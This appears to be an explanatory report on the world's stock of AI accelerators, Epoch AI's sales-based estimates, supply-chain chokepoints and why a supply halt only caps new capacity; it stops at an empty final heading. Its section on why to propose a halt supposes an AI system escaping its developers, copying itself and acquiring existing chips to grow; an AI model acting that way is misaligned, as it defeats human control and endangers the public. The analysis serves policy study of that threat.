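# The installed stock of AI chips and why a supply halt only caps new capacity

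## Accelerators, installed stock and what a supply halt stops

Accelerators, or AI chips, are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. A supply halt is an end to deliveries of new accelerators, whether by law, agreement, sabotage, war or disaster. It looks like a practical way to restrain a dangerous AI system because nearly all advanced accelerators depend on a few companies in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States. A halt would stop the world's computing power from growing once the chips already on their way had arrived, but it would not switch off any chip that is already running. The five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public data on AI hardware.

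### What accelerators do

An accelerator is a chip that performs a vast number of simple multiplications and additions at the same time, whereas an ordinary processor works quickly through a few long sequences of instructions. Accelerators suit AI models because the models consist largely of big tables of numbers to multiply together. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs (graphics processing units, named after the graphics chips they descend from), Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Nvidia's H100, a Hopper chip that began shipping in late 2022, can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to *NVIDIA H100 SXM*, a data sheet from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

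One such chip is still far too slow to produce a leading model. The computation that produces a model is called a training run, and its size is measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. Epoch AI estimates that the training run for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A single H100 running at top speed would need about 8,000 years to do that. A hundred thousand of them would need a month at top speed, or two to three months at the fraction of top speed that real workloads reach. Developers therefore link thousands of chips together. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 for GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly 25,000 of a faster type for GPT-4 in 2023, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the AI policy think tank IAPS.

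Inference, which means running a trained model to produce output, needs many chips because a large model does not fit on one and each copy can serve only so many users at once. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80, so one copy needs at least thirteen chips. When Epoch AI examined how much demand the world's hardware could meet, it imagined one open model, Kimi K2.6, running on 3.4 million Nvidia chips in linked racks of 72. Training and inference can largely share hardware, so an owner can move chips from serving customers to training the next model.

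### The H100-equivalent

Accelerators differ so much in speed that a bare count of them means little. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, therefore converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides a chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. ("Dense" means that the figure doesn't count operations skipped because they involve zeros.) Google's TPUv7 is rated at about 2.3, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI's quarterly sales table implies ratings of about 0.32 for the A100, the H100's predecessor, and about 0.15 for the H20, which Nvidia slowed down to comply with American rules on exports to China.

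Epoch AI calls the H100e an imperfect proxy because it is based on specifications on paper. Its clearest omission is memory. According to the think tank IFP, Nvidia's H200 contains the same logic die (the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic) as the H100. It also has the same 8-bit speed, so it counts as one H100e, but it has 76% more memory and moves data to and from that memory 43% faster. According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*, the H200 produces materially more output per chip on inference tasks limited by memory.

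The H100e count also does not account for networking. A hundred thousand H100s in one building and a hundred thousand scattered over fifty cities have the same H100e, but the first group is much better suited to a single large training run. The count also leaves out utilisation, the share of peak speed that a real workload achieves. A cluster running at 60% does twice the work of an identical cluster at 30%.

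These gaps are large enough to change estimates of growth. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduces an index that compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applies that index to sales data and finds that capacity for agentic inference (AI working through long, many-step tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year in which 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. H100e is the best common unit available for adding up chips, but it probably understates how much more inference the newest chips in the stock can do.

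### Stock and flow

The cars on a country's roads are a stock. The new cars that dealers hand over each month are a flow. If every car factory closed tonight, tomorrow's traffic would be as heavy as today's, and for a few weeks it might even get heavier as dealers cleared their lots. After that it would thin out over many years, as old cars broke down. Accelerators follow the same sum:

*stock at the end of the year = stock at the start + chips added − chips retired*

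A halt removes the middle term and nothing else.

New deliveries make up an unusually large share of the accelerator stock. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e), tripled during 2025, so two thirds of the computing power available at the end of the year was added that year. Had deliveries stopped on 1 January 2025, the world would have ended the year with at most a third of the computing power it had. A halt on 1 January 2026 would have left the whole tripled stock in place. When deliveries are growing this fast, a halt prevents a great deal of future computing power from being added, but each year of delay also multiplies the stock it leaves in place.

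The word "stock" can refer to two quantities. The sold stock is every accelerator delivered to buyers so far, whether or not it is running. The operational stock is the accelerators installed, powered and usable at a given date. Epoch AI's database measures the sold stock. It is meant to count chips that are delivered and ready to install, including some that are not yet online, and it does not subtract chips that owners have scrapped. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from January 2026, gives a total sold stock of more than 15 million H100e.

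Epoch AI ignores retirements because deliveries have grown so fast that the losses barely affect the total. This is reasonable during rapid growth but not under a halt, because once the last deliveries are installed, only retirements change the stock.

### The supply chain and where it could stop

Designing a leading accelerator takes a year or longer, IAPS estimates. The designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei) rely on specialised software from firms such as Cadence and Synopsys, which the think tank MacroPolo lists among the industry's chokepoints. Most designers then send their files to TSMC in Taiwan, which prints the circuits onto silicon wafers in hundreds of steps. TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced fabrication. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds.

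Each logic die then needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of very fast memory chips that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. TSMC joins the die and memory on a thin silicon base, a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI estimates that the die is fabricated roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and is packaged roughly 8 weeks before, though it treats these estimates as uncertain ranges.

Finished chips go into servers. Nvidia sells some complete servers, but companies such as Dell and Supermicro appear to assemble most of them, according to Epoch AI. If the buyer is abroad, the seller may need an export licence. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and has both tightened and loosened the rules in that time. After shipping, the servers are installed, which requires a building, networking, cooling and power delivery. The chips stay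 in a warehouse until the site has enough electricity to run them. A current chip draws around 1,000 watts and a data centre uses about twice what its chips alone require, so a site with 100,000 chips needs some 200 megawatts.

Somebody could interrupt the chain at any of these links, with very different results.

| Link | Who could stop it | What would still arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Chip designers, design-software firms, their governments | Chips of existing designs, indefinitely |
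| Lithography machines | ASML, the Dutch government | Chips from factories that already have the machines |
| Wafer fabrication | TSMC, Taiwan's government, a war or earthquake | About 16 weeks of chips, from dies already made |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron, their governments | About 8 weeks of chips, plus any that stored memory allows |
| Packaging | TSMC, Taiwan's government | About 8 weeks of chips already packaged |
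| Server assembly | Dell, Supermicro and many others | Finished servers, and chips sent to other assemblers |
| Export licence | The exporting country, chiefly the United States | Domestic sales, sales to permitted countries, smuggled chips |
| Shipping | Carriers, customs services, a naval blockade | Chips already landed or that cross no border |
| Installation | Data-centre owners, builders, planning authorities | New chips, which would stay in storage |
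| Power | Utilities, grid regulators | New chips, which would stay in storage |

A supply halt would affect AI most narrowly if it targeted memory or packaging. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Most of the remaining dies went into products such as phones, personal computers and networking equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Closing TSMC's leading factories would therefore hit those industries too. A government that wanted to stop the production of accelerators and little else would do better to focus on the three makers of high-bandwidth memory.

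Export licences are the control that governments have used in practice, but they are poorly suited to a worldwide halt. About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and an American export ban does not restrict those deliveries. Smugglers also evade export controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

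Electricity differs from every link above it in the table because a utility that refuses to connect new chips could also cut off old ones. That would be a shutdown, which is much harder to order than a supply halt. The order would have to reach every running data centre, whichever government it is under, and would also stop any other work at the site.

### Why propose a halt, and what it leaves running

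The case for a supply halt as a lever over an AI system that its developers no longer control is that chips are harder to reproduce than software. A trained model is a set of files that anyone who holds them can copy to another continent in hours, and an escaped system might make such copies itself. Shutting it down directly would mean finding every copy and getting access to every machine that hosts one. Chips have to be manufactured, and they come from a few large factories at known addresses, so a halt works even if nobody knows where the system is. Cutting off new chips denies the system a means of growth, since more chips would let it run more copies of itself and train stronger successors.

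A halt is also mild compared with the alternatives, because hospitals, banks and ordinary users would keep the computing power they already have. The same feature limits how much a halt can restrain AI, since it stops the supply of new chips but leaves installed ones running. A system that occupied 100,000 H100s the day before a halt would still occupy them the day after.

The system could also grow beyond 100,000 H100e during a halt, because a halt caps the world's total computing power but not the share that any one user can rent, buy or steal. The January 2026 count was 15 million H100e, so the system could in principle grow 150-fold without any new chips. Whether it could get hold of the existing chips depends on security and on who controls the data centres, and a supply halt changes neither.

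How much a halt would achieve therefore depends mostly on the size of the remaining stock, including part-made chips that would still be added to it, and on how many years that stock would last without replacements. It also depends on how capable an AI system could become on that fixed amount of hardware, especially if better algorithms kept getting more out of each chip. Timing matters too, because the halt might come just after a system escaped its developers' control or only once the system no longer needed people to keep its machines running.

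## Counting the world's AI accelerators from sales, ownership and trade records

Chip designers rarely publish how many accelerators they sell, so researchers have to estimate the stock from what the companies do publish, which is mostly revenue. Epoch AI estimates the stock of chips sold by six designers this way: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon, a smaller Chinese firm. The estimates are more reliable for some designers than for others. The Nvidia estimate is probably accurate to within about 15%, but Epoch AI once had to cut its figure for Amazon's main chip nearly in half.

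### Nvidia: revenue divided by price

Nvidia accounts for about two thirds of the computing power sold, so errors in estimating its sales matter most. Epoch AI starts with the data-centre revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter and subtracts networking revenue (from the cables and switches that connect chips). That leaves "compute" revenue, usually 80 to 85% of the total. Epoch AI treats 95 to 99% of this as hardware and the rest as software and cloud rental. It then splits the hardware revenue between chip models, using what Nvidia tells investors about each product, and divides each model's share by an average price based on press reports and analysts' estimates.

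In the quarter that ended on 26 October 2025, for example, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $51.2 billion, Converge Digest reported. Compute made up 84% of data-centre revenue over the first three quarters of that financial year, which implies about $43 billion of compute revenue for the quarter. Counting 97% of that as hardware leaves about $42 billion. Epoch AI's quarterly sales table implies that Hopper chips brought in about 5% of this. About two thirds of the Blackwell revenue came from the B300 and the rest from the slightly older B200. The prices below are the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges, and the B300 and B200 each count as about 2.53 H100e.

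| Chip | Revenue | Average price | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100 and H200) | $2.1 billion | $25,600 | 82,000 | 82,000 |
| B200 | $13.3 billion | $37,000 | 359,000 | 910,000 |
| B300 | $26.6 billion | $43,000 | 619,000 | 1,560,000 |
| Total | $42.0 billion | | 1.06 million | 2.55 million |

Price is the least reliable input to the estimate. A rack of 72 B200s costs $2.6 million according to the bank HSBC and $3.2 to $3.5 million according to SemiAnalysis, and both prices include networking gear, which Nvidia reports separately in its accounts. Epoch AI therefore uses price ranges of $33,000 to $42,000 for a B200 and $38,000 to $49,000 for a B300. The lowest prices imply that Nvidia sold 1.1 million Blackwells in the quarter, and the highest imply about 860,000.

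Epoch AI's estimate for the last calendar quarter of 2025 is 2,957,362 H100 equivalents (H100e). Most of the chips were Blackwells, each of which counts as more than one H100e, so the number of physical GPUs was nearer 1.2 million. *The 1 Number That Shows Why Nvidia Is Not Done Growing* (Duprey, 2026) mistakenly calls the H100e estimate "a unit-volume figure". The estimate's final digits are not meaningful, and Epoch AI leaves its figures unrounded only because they add up slightly more accurately that way.

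Outsiders have had one good chance to test the method against Nvidia's own figures. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, excluding China. (His slide showed 6 million Blackwells because he counted the two dies in each package separately.) Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell. Huang's figures come to 11.6 million H100 equivalents and the model's to 10.7 million, a 7% shortfall that is small for an estimate that depends on press reports of prices.

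The Hopper half of that test is weaker evidence, because the model matches Huang's figure partly as a result of Epoch AI adjusting it to. According to its change log, Epoch found a bug in January 2026 that had made its prices for 2024 and 2025 too high. Fixing the bug raised the Hopper estimate above what Nvidia had apparently sold, so the researchers raised their price assumptions slightly and ended with almost the same total as before. The Blackwell gap is a better guide to how wrong the method can be when there is no known figure to adjust it to.

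### Google, Amazon and the smaller designers

Google designs its TPUs with Broadcom, which orders them from TSMC and sells them to Google. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2025 financial year, and its managers have put custom accelerators at roughly 65% of that, or $13 billion. Epoch AI attributes around $12 billion of this to Google. Google doesn't publish what it pays per chip, so Epoch AI builds a price from the bottom up. It adds the cost of the logic die, the memory, the packaging and the circuit board, which for a TPUv7 comes to about $5,000, and then allows for Broadcom's gross margin:

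*price = production cost ÷ (1 − margin)*

At a 60% margin, the TPUv7 would sell for about $12,500, close to the $12,000 that Epoch AI uses. One semiconductor research firm puts the price at $8,000. If that is right, the same money bought 50% more chips than Epoch AI's price implies.

Estimating the number of TPUs from Broadcom's AI chip revenue is getting harder, because it now requires an estimate of Google's share of that revenue as well as the price per chip. Google used to account for nearly all of it, but CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has also begun shipping chips for OpenAI. Broadcom's AI chip revenue reached $16.7 billion in a single quarter in mid-2026, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*.

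Amazon mostly uses its Trainium chips in its own data centres and doesn't break out their revenue by quarter. In January 2026 Epoch AI inferred from satellite images and analysts' reports that Amazon had deployed about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, and said it was "relatively confident" that the total exceeded 2 million. In February Amazon told investors that it had 1.4 million. Epoch AI adopted the lower figure in March, which by its own ratings reduced its estimate of the world's stock by about 740,000 H100e. In January it had also raised its estimate of TPU computing power by 36%, after deciding that Google moves to new generations faster than Epoch AI had assumed.

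The remaining designers contribute less to the total. AMD disclosed more than $5 billion in AI chip revenue for 2024, but for most quarters Epoch AI has to guess what share of AMD's data-centre revenue comes from AI chips. It has no revenue model for Huawei and instead weighs other analysts' figures, which lead it to estimate about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, or 530,000 H100e. The US Commerce Department put the number at 200,000, possibly because it counted only chips made entirely inside China. For Cambricon, Epoch AI takes the total units sold from the company's annual report and subtracts about 7,000 small embedded chips to get 110,000 accelerators. At 0.26 H100e each, they are worth about 29,000 H100e, which is less than the error in the estimate of one quarter's sales for almost any Nvidia product.

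According to Epoch AI, most of the database's 90% intervals span about a factor of two, or 1.5 times in either direction from the median. Nvidia's are narrower. The interval for B300s sold in the third quarter of 2025 runs from 461,000 to 638,000, with a median of 541,000. The interval for Google's TPUv7, then just entering production, runs from 24,000 to 78,000. Summing many rows cancels some of the error, but a mistaken price for a Blackwell affects the estimate for every quarter in which Nvidia sold Blackwells. The true figure can also differ from the estimate by more than 1.5 times, as it did for Trainium2, where the estimate turned out 1.8 times too high.

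### The total so far

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that Epoch AI first published a world total, of more than 15 million H100e, on 8 January 2026. The Nvidia revenue data behind that total ended in October 2025, so it reflects an earlier date than its publication. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) put the stock of chips sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100e. No later total has appeared, so a figure for late 2026 has to be extrapolated.

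| Date | Sold stock, H100e | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 0.3 million | Sum of Epoch AI's January 2026 table, almost all Nvidia |
| End of 2023 | 1.6 million | Same table, Nvidia and Google only |
| End of 2024 | 6.9 million | Same table, five designers, before the Trainium2 cut |
| September 2025 | about 16 million | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| End of 2025 | about 20 million | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
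| September 2026 | about 42 million | Extrapolation from sales growth |

The last row extrapolates from the final quarter of 2025, when the five largest designers sold about 4.5 million H100e, according to Epoch AI figures republished by the chart site Voronoi: 2.96 million from Nvidia, 976,000 from Google, 226,000 from AMD, 221,000 from Amazon and 132,000 from Huawei. If quarterly sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, or about 26% a quarter, the next three quarters added 5.7, 7.1 and 8.9 million. That brings the total to about 42 million by the end of September 2026 and 53 million by the end of the year.

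Two pieces of evidence suggest that this isn't far off. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* series put a year's growth in 8-bit computing capacity at 2.6-fold. If that year ended in September and the figure describes the whole stock, 16 million becomes 42 million. Epoch AI also estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 2.5 times the figure in Epoch AI's sales table for the same quarter of 2025. Both pieces of evidence come from Epoch AI's sales estimates, so they would share any error in them.

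The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million chips by late 2025, which coincidentally matches the figure of 20 million H100e. Millions of slow older chips offset the fast Blackwells, so the average chip sold was equivalent to about one H100. The two numbers will diverge as new generations make up more of the total.

### Doubling every seven months, or every nine

In January 2026 Epoch AI announced that global AI computing capacity was doubling every 7 months. In October it announced that new capacity was doubling every 9 months. Both figures describe growth in sales rather than in the installed stock. Epoch AI describes the 7-month figure as covering total available capacity, but it fitted the trend line to the computing power sold in each quarter.

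The main difference is the starting date. Sales grew 3.3-fold a year from 2022 onward, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1, and 2.5-fold a year from 2024 onward. The years from 2022 include the rush of H100 buying that followed ChatGPT, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold in a year, according to Epoch AI. To turn an annual growth factor into a doubling time:

*doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln (annual growth factor)*

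Growth by a factor of 3.3 a year means doubling every 7.0 months, and growth by a factor of 2.5 means doubling every 9.1 months. Growth may have slowed further in 2026, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and any slowdown may only reflect buyers waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by July.

Epoch AI estimates that the installed stock tripled in 2025, a doubling time of about 7.6 months, while buyers added 2.7 times as much capacity as in 2024. The stock can grow faster than sales for a while after a surge because it starts from a small base. If sales settle at 2.5-fold annual growth, a doubling time of about 9 months, the stock's growth will slow towards the same rate. The 9-month figure is the useful one for a halt in late 2026 because it describes the deliveries that the halt would stop.

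### Who owns the stock, who uses it and where it is

Epoch AI estimates that five American cloud and internet companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held about a quarter of the world total, roughly 5 million H100 equivalents, and Meta about a tenth. These estimates rest partly on assumptions. Epoch AI assigns every TPU to Google, every Trainium to Amazon and every Ascend to Chinese customers, and it assigns most AMD chips to Meta and Microsoft by carrying forward estimates from 2024. The TPU and Trainium assumptions are safe for 2025, but Google has since agreed to let outside customers such as Anthropic buy TPUs directly.

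Ownership is a poor guide to who uses AI chips, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers had for research, training and inference in December 2025.

| Developer | Median, H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
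| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI has disclosed that the data centres it rents had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* converts this capacity into chips by assuming that each year's additions match the mix of GPUs Nvidia was selling at the time. Epoch AI got a broadly similar number from press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. The figures for DeepMind and Meta are much less certain, because Google and Meta also use chips for advertising and recommendations, Google rents many to cloud customers, and neither company publishes a full breakdown.

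The median estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI concluded in May that the five probably had less than half of the world's running computing power. This is likely but not certain, because it depends on how long new chips take to install. If chips start running one quarter after their sale, 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 and the five developers had 38% of them. If the lag is two quarters, only 12 million were running and the five had 51%.

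If the 38% figure is right, the five developers could together expand their computing power 2.6-fold during a halt by renting or buying the rest of the world's chips, provided the owners agreed. OpenAI alone could expand about ninefold. Such transfers already happen. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100e, for which it may pay up to $15 billion a year as part of a larger deal. This moved computing power from one developer to another without changing the world's total.

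The stock is just as concentrated by location. About 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to customs and production records that Epoch AI published in October 2026. The American share nearly equals the share of the five big owners by coincidence, since those companies also run data centres abroad and many other firms own chips in America.

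A rough check supports the Chinese figure. Chinese companies held about 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025, or about 6% of 20 million, without counting smuggled chips, according to a New York Times report quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e raises China's share to 9%. Chinese firms also rent chips in other countries, which Epoch AI notes is generally legal under American rules. Neither number includes these rented chips, so Chinese developers can use more chips than are in China. China also bought heavily before some of the controls took effect, which matters more for how countries respond to a cut-off than for the world total.

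### Checking the count against buildings, power and customs records

Investors' websites, newspapers and chart-makers mostly repeat Epoch AI's numbers, so their agreement doesn't show that the numbers are right. Federal Reserve staff (2026) also used Epoch AI's data for their chart of computing clusters, and treated the Chinese portion as a lower bound. Testing Epoch AI's numbers requires independent evidence.

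One way to count AI chips is to start with the data centres that house them. Epoch AI keeps a separate database of these sites. Its researchers use satellite images, permits and company statements to estimate how much power each site can supply to its computers and work out the likely number of chips. An earlier count of this kind, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covered only 10 to 20% of existing capacity. By September 2026 the database held 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and by November it held 96.

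Epoch AI estimates that those 96 sites can supply 15.1 gigawatts to their computers. Four of the largest, for which it gives both power and computing capacity, average 1.08 million H100e per gigawatt. At that rate, all 96 would hold about 16 million H100e, or somewhat less, since smaller and older sites tend to have less efficient chips. If they still make up around 44% of the total, the world had perhaps 30 to 37 million H100e running in late 2026. That is less than the extrapolated 42 million sold by September, but the gap is reasonable given how long installation takes.

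This support is weaker than it seems because the 44% is a share of the world total, which Epoch AI presumably took from its own sales data. Dividing by 44% therefore partly recovers the number it put in. The buildings alone establish a floor of roughly 14 to 16 million H100e. Trainium2 is the clearest case in which a company's disclosure has tested an estimate based on buildings, and the estimate did poorly. Epoch AI's later site-based model gave a central figure of 1.9 million chips, with a range of 1.3 to 2.7 million, against Amazon's figure of 1.4 million.

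Site databases also list capacity that owners plan to build years ahead. For example, Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart drawn from Epoch AI's 86 sites, runs past 2029. Comparing those planned totals with the chips already running would greatly overstate the listed sites' share.

The world's 86 largest sites hold at least 44% of the stock, because they must hold at least as much as the 86 sites researchers have found. By Epoch AI's figures, the five largest known sites held 4.4 million H100e in November 2026, or about an eighth of a running stock of 35 million.

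Electricity use gives a cruder check. The 15 million H100e of January 2026 would draw just over 10 gigawatts for the chips alone, according to Epoch AI, and about twice that with servers and cooling. Epoch separately describes AI data centres in late 2025 as having "roughly tens of gigawatts" of capacity, which is consistent with this stock but also with one half or twice as large. Estimating the number of chips from power capacity is unreliable even for a single site, because the ratio varies. Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which is filled with Trainium2 chips, has 0.79 million H100e per gigawatt, while OpenAI's site at Abilene in Texas has 1.24 million. Average consumption is also only 60 to 80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance, so an estimate based on electricity bills would understate the installed stock.

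Customs records are better at showing where chips went than how many exist. Officials record the value of goods that cross a border, so a chip can appear more than once if it passes through several countries between the factory and the data centre. A chip that stays in the country where it was made never appears, so Epoch AI adds data on domestic production. The resulting 72% and 10% are shares of computing power, and converting them to H100e requires a world total from another source.

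These checks are too imprecise to correct the sales count, but they make it unlikely that the count is off several-fold. The best single piece of evidence is still Huang's disclosure, which covers more than half of everything sold by then.

### What the count leaves out

Epoch AI judges that accelerators from other makers probably add less than 10% to the world's computing power, though it says its research on most of them is shallow. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips, but most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Microsoft has its Maia chip, and Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova sell others. Intel hoped to sell 200,000 to 250,000 of its Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each about equal to an H100 on paper, but it wrote off $361 million of Gaudi stock that year and probably fell short. Epoch AI also left Amazon's Trainium3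 out of its February 2026 estimate for lack of evidence, although Morgan Stanley had forecast 180,000 of those chips for 2025.

Gaming GPUs are also missing, as are Nvidia's chips for workstations and cars. Together these products bring in only about a tenth of Nvidia's revenue, and they are poorly suited to large AI jobs. They could still run small models, so they are relevant to any scenario where an AI system has to run on whatever hardware it can find.

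The world total of 20 million already includes smuggled chips, because Nvidia booked the revenue when it sold them. They are counted under whichever buyer or country first took delivery, so smuggling distorts the split by country.

Retirements make the count too high, unlike the missing makers, which make it too low. The error from retirements is small so far because chips sold before 2024 make up less than a tenth of the total. The delay between sale and first use has a much larger effect. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, between 4 and 8 million were not yet in use.

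## Chips made or sold but not yet running

The pipeline is everything makers have built or partly built that isn't running yet. Two of its four pools are unsold, and the other two are part of the sold stock.

| Pool | Where it is | Sold? |
|---|---|---|
| Part-made wafers and stored memory | TSMC, packaging firms, memory makers, chip designers | No |
| Finished chips at makers | Nvidia and the other designers | No |
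| Servers in transit or at assemblers | Foxconn, Dell, Supermicro, carriers | Usually |
| Delivered chips waiting for buildings or power | Buyers' warehouses and unfinished halls | Yes |

Company accounts don't separate the pools cleanly. Nvidia's inventory and production time give a rough size for the unsold pools. The best evidence for the size of the sold pools is the deployment lag, the time between a chip's sale and its first use.

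### Dies, memory and finished chips that makers still hold

Nvidia held $39.7 billion of inventory on 25 October 2026, according to Insider's *NVIDIA reported $115.8 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2027* (2026), a summary of the company's filings. Its gross margin for the quarter was 74.8%, so the goods it sold cost about $29 billion, and its inventory equalled about four months of sales at cost. Boardroom Alpha puts the inventory a year earlier at $19.8 billion, which also works out at about four months. Inventory has doubled because sales have doubled, and the figures show no sign of unsold chips piling up.

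Only part of the four months of inventory, measured at cost, is finished chips. Game Industry Library's (2025) summary of an earlier Nvidia filing lists raw materials, part-made goods and finished goods in the total. A dollar of memory adds as much to the total as a dollar of finished chips, but Nvidia can't make accelerators from memory without dies to go with it. The total may also leave out goods still being made in other companies' factories. Supply Chain Market's *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners To Support AI Infrastructure Buildout* (2026) names TSMC, Amkor, SPIL and Foxconn among the firms that make, package or assemble Nvidia's products.

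Production times give a second estimate. Epoch AI puts the time from fabricating a die to shipping the finished chip at roughly 16 weeks, or a little under four months. This is close to the inventory figure, though partly by coincidence. By extrapolation, the world's chip designers sold about 9 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026. If the dies for the next 16 weeks of shipments already existed at the end of September, they represented about 11 million H100e at that pace, or 14 million if sales kept growing by 26% a quarter. About half of those dies had already been packaged.

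Nvidia's supply commitments are much larger, at $390 billion, but almost all of them are promises to buy things that nobody has made yet. Insider attributes the latest rise mainly to long-term contracts for memory. The comparable figure a year earlier was $50.3 billion. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts the total at $540 billion once commitments to customers are included. At the current cost of sales, $390 billion would pay for more than three years of Nvidia's output. Nvidia is also paying suppliers to expand packaging, testing and substrates (the boards that chips sit on). *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) reports that this capacity will arrive from 2027 through 2028. This planned supply affects how fast the stock would grow without a halt, but very little of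 it would go ahead under one.

### The deployment lag

The clearest published installation times come from CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia GPUs. Epoch AI notes that in May 2025 CoreWeave disclosed a "~3 month installation time" between receiving hardware and earning money from it, and that by late 2025 this had fallen to "within weeks". These times are measured from delivery, but Nvidia may book the revenue earlier, when it sells the GPUs to a server maker that still has to build and ship the servers. Other buyers may well be slower than CoreWeave, a specialist whose income depends on getting GPUs running quickly.

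Epoch AI assumes that chips start running between half a quarter and two quarters after they are sold, with a median of about one quarter. The chips running on any date are then those that had been sold one lag earlier. The table applies this to the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 and to extrapolated sales up to September 2026. The half-quarter figures assume steady growth within each quarter.

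| Lag | Running, end of 2025 | Sold but not running | Running, September 2026 | Sold but not running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a quarter | 18 million | 2 million | 37 million | 5 million |
| One quarter | 16 million | 4 million | 33 million | 9 million |
| Two quarters | 12 million | 8 million | 26 million | 16 million |

The number of chips waiting to be installed roughly doubled in nine months, even though installation did not slow. This number grows in step with sales, so an increase does not by itself show that data centres are falling behind.

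The count of data-centre sites puts running capacity in November 2026 at 30 to 37 million H100e. Cumulative sales had passed that range three to six months earlier, which loosely suggests a lag of one to two quarters between a chip's sale and its operation.

New products sometimes start running much sooner. Nvidia first shipped racks of its Vera Rubin chips in the quarter ending 25 October, and by mid-November racks were operating at five cloud companies, according to *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026). But everyone involved has reason to hurry the first few racks of a new generation into service, so they are a poor guide to how soon the rest of the $20 billion of Rubin systems sold that quarter will start running.

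Nvidia's accounts contain one hint that the lag between selling chips and running them is growing. Customers owed the company $81 billion in October 2026, equal to about 64 days of revenue, compared with 53 days a year earlier. Insider attributes the increase to the Rubin launch and to longer payment terms for reliable customers. Buyers with nowhere to install their chips might also ask for longer to pay, but the totals aren't detailed enough to distinguish these explanations.

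Estrada (2026) reports in *With Jensen Huang back as CEO, Nvidia’s SEC probe puts CFO Colette* that the US Securities and Exchange Commission is investigating Nvidia's accounting practices, though the investigation's precise focus is unclear. Nvidia has also helped AI startups finance purchases of its chips, which makes the underlying demand harder to judge. The investigation doesn't establish that anything is wrong, but if Nvidia booked some sales early, the lag measured from those sales would overstate how long the chips sat waiting.

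### Are $200 billion of GPUs sitting in warehouses?

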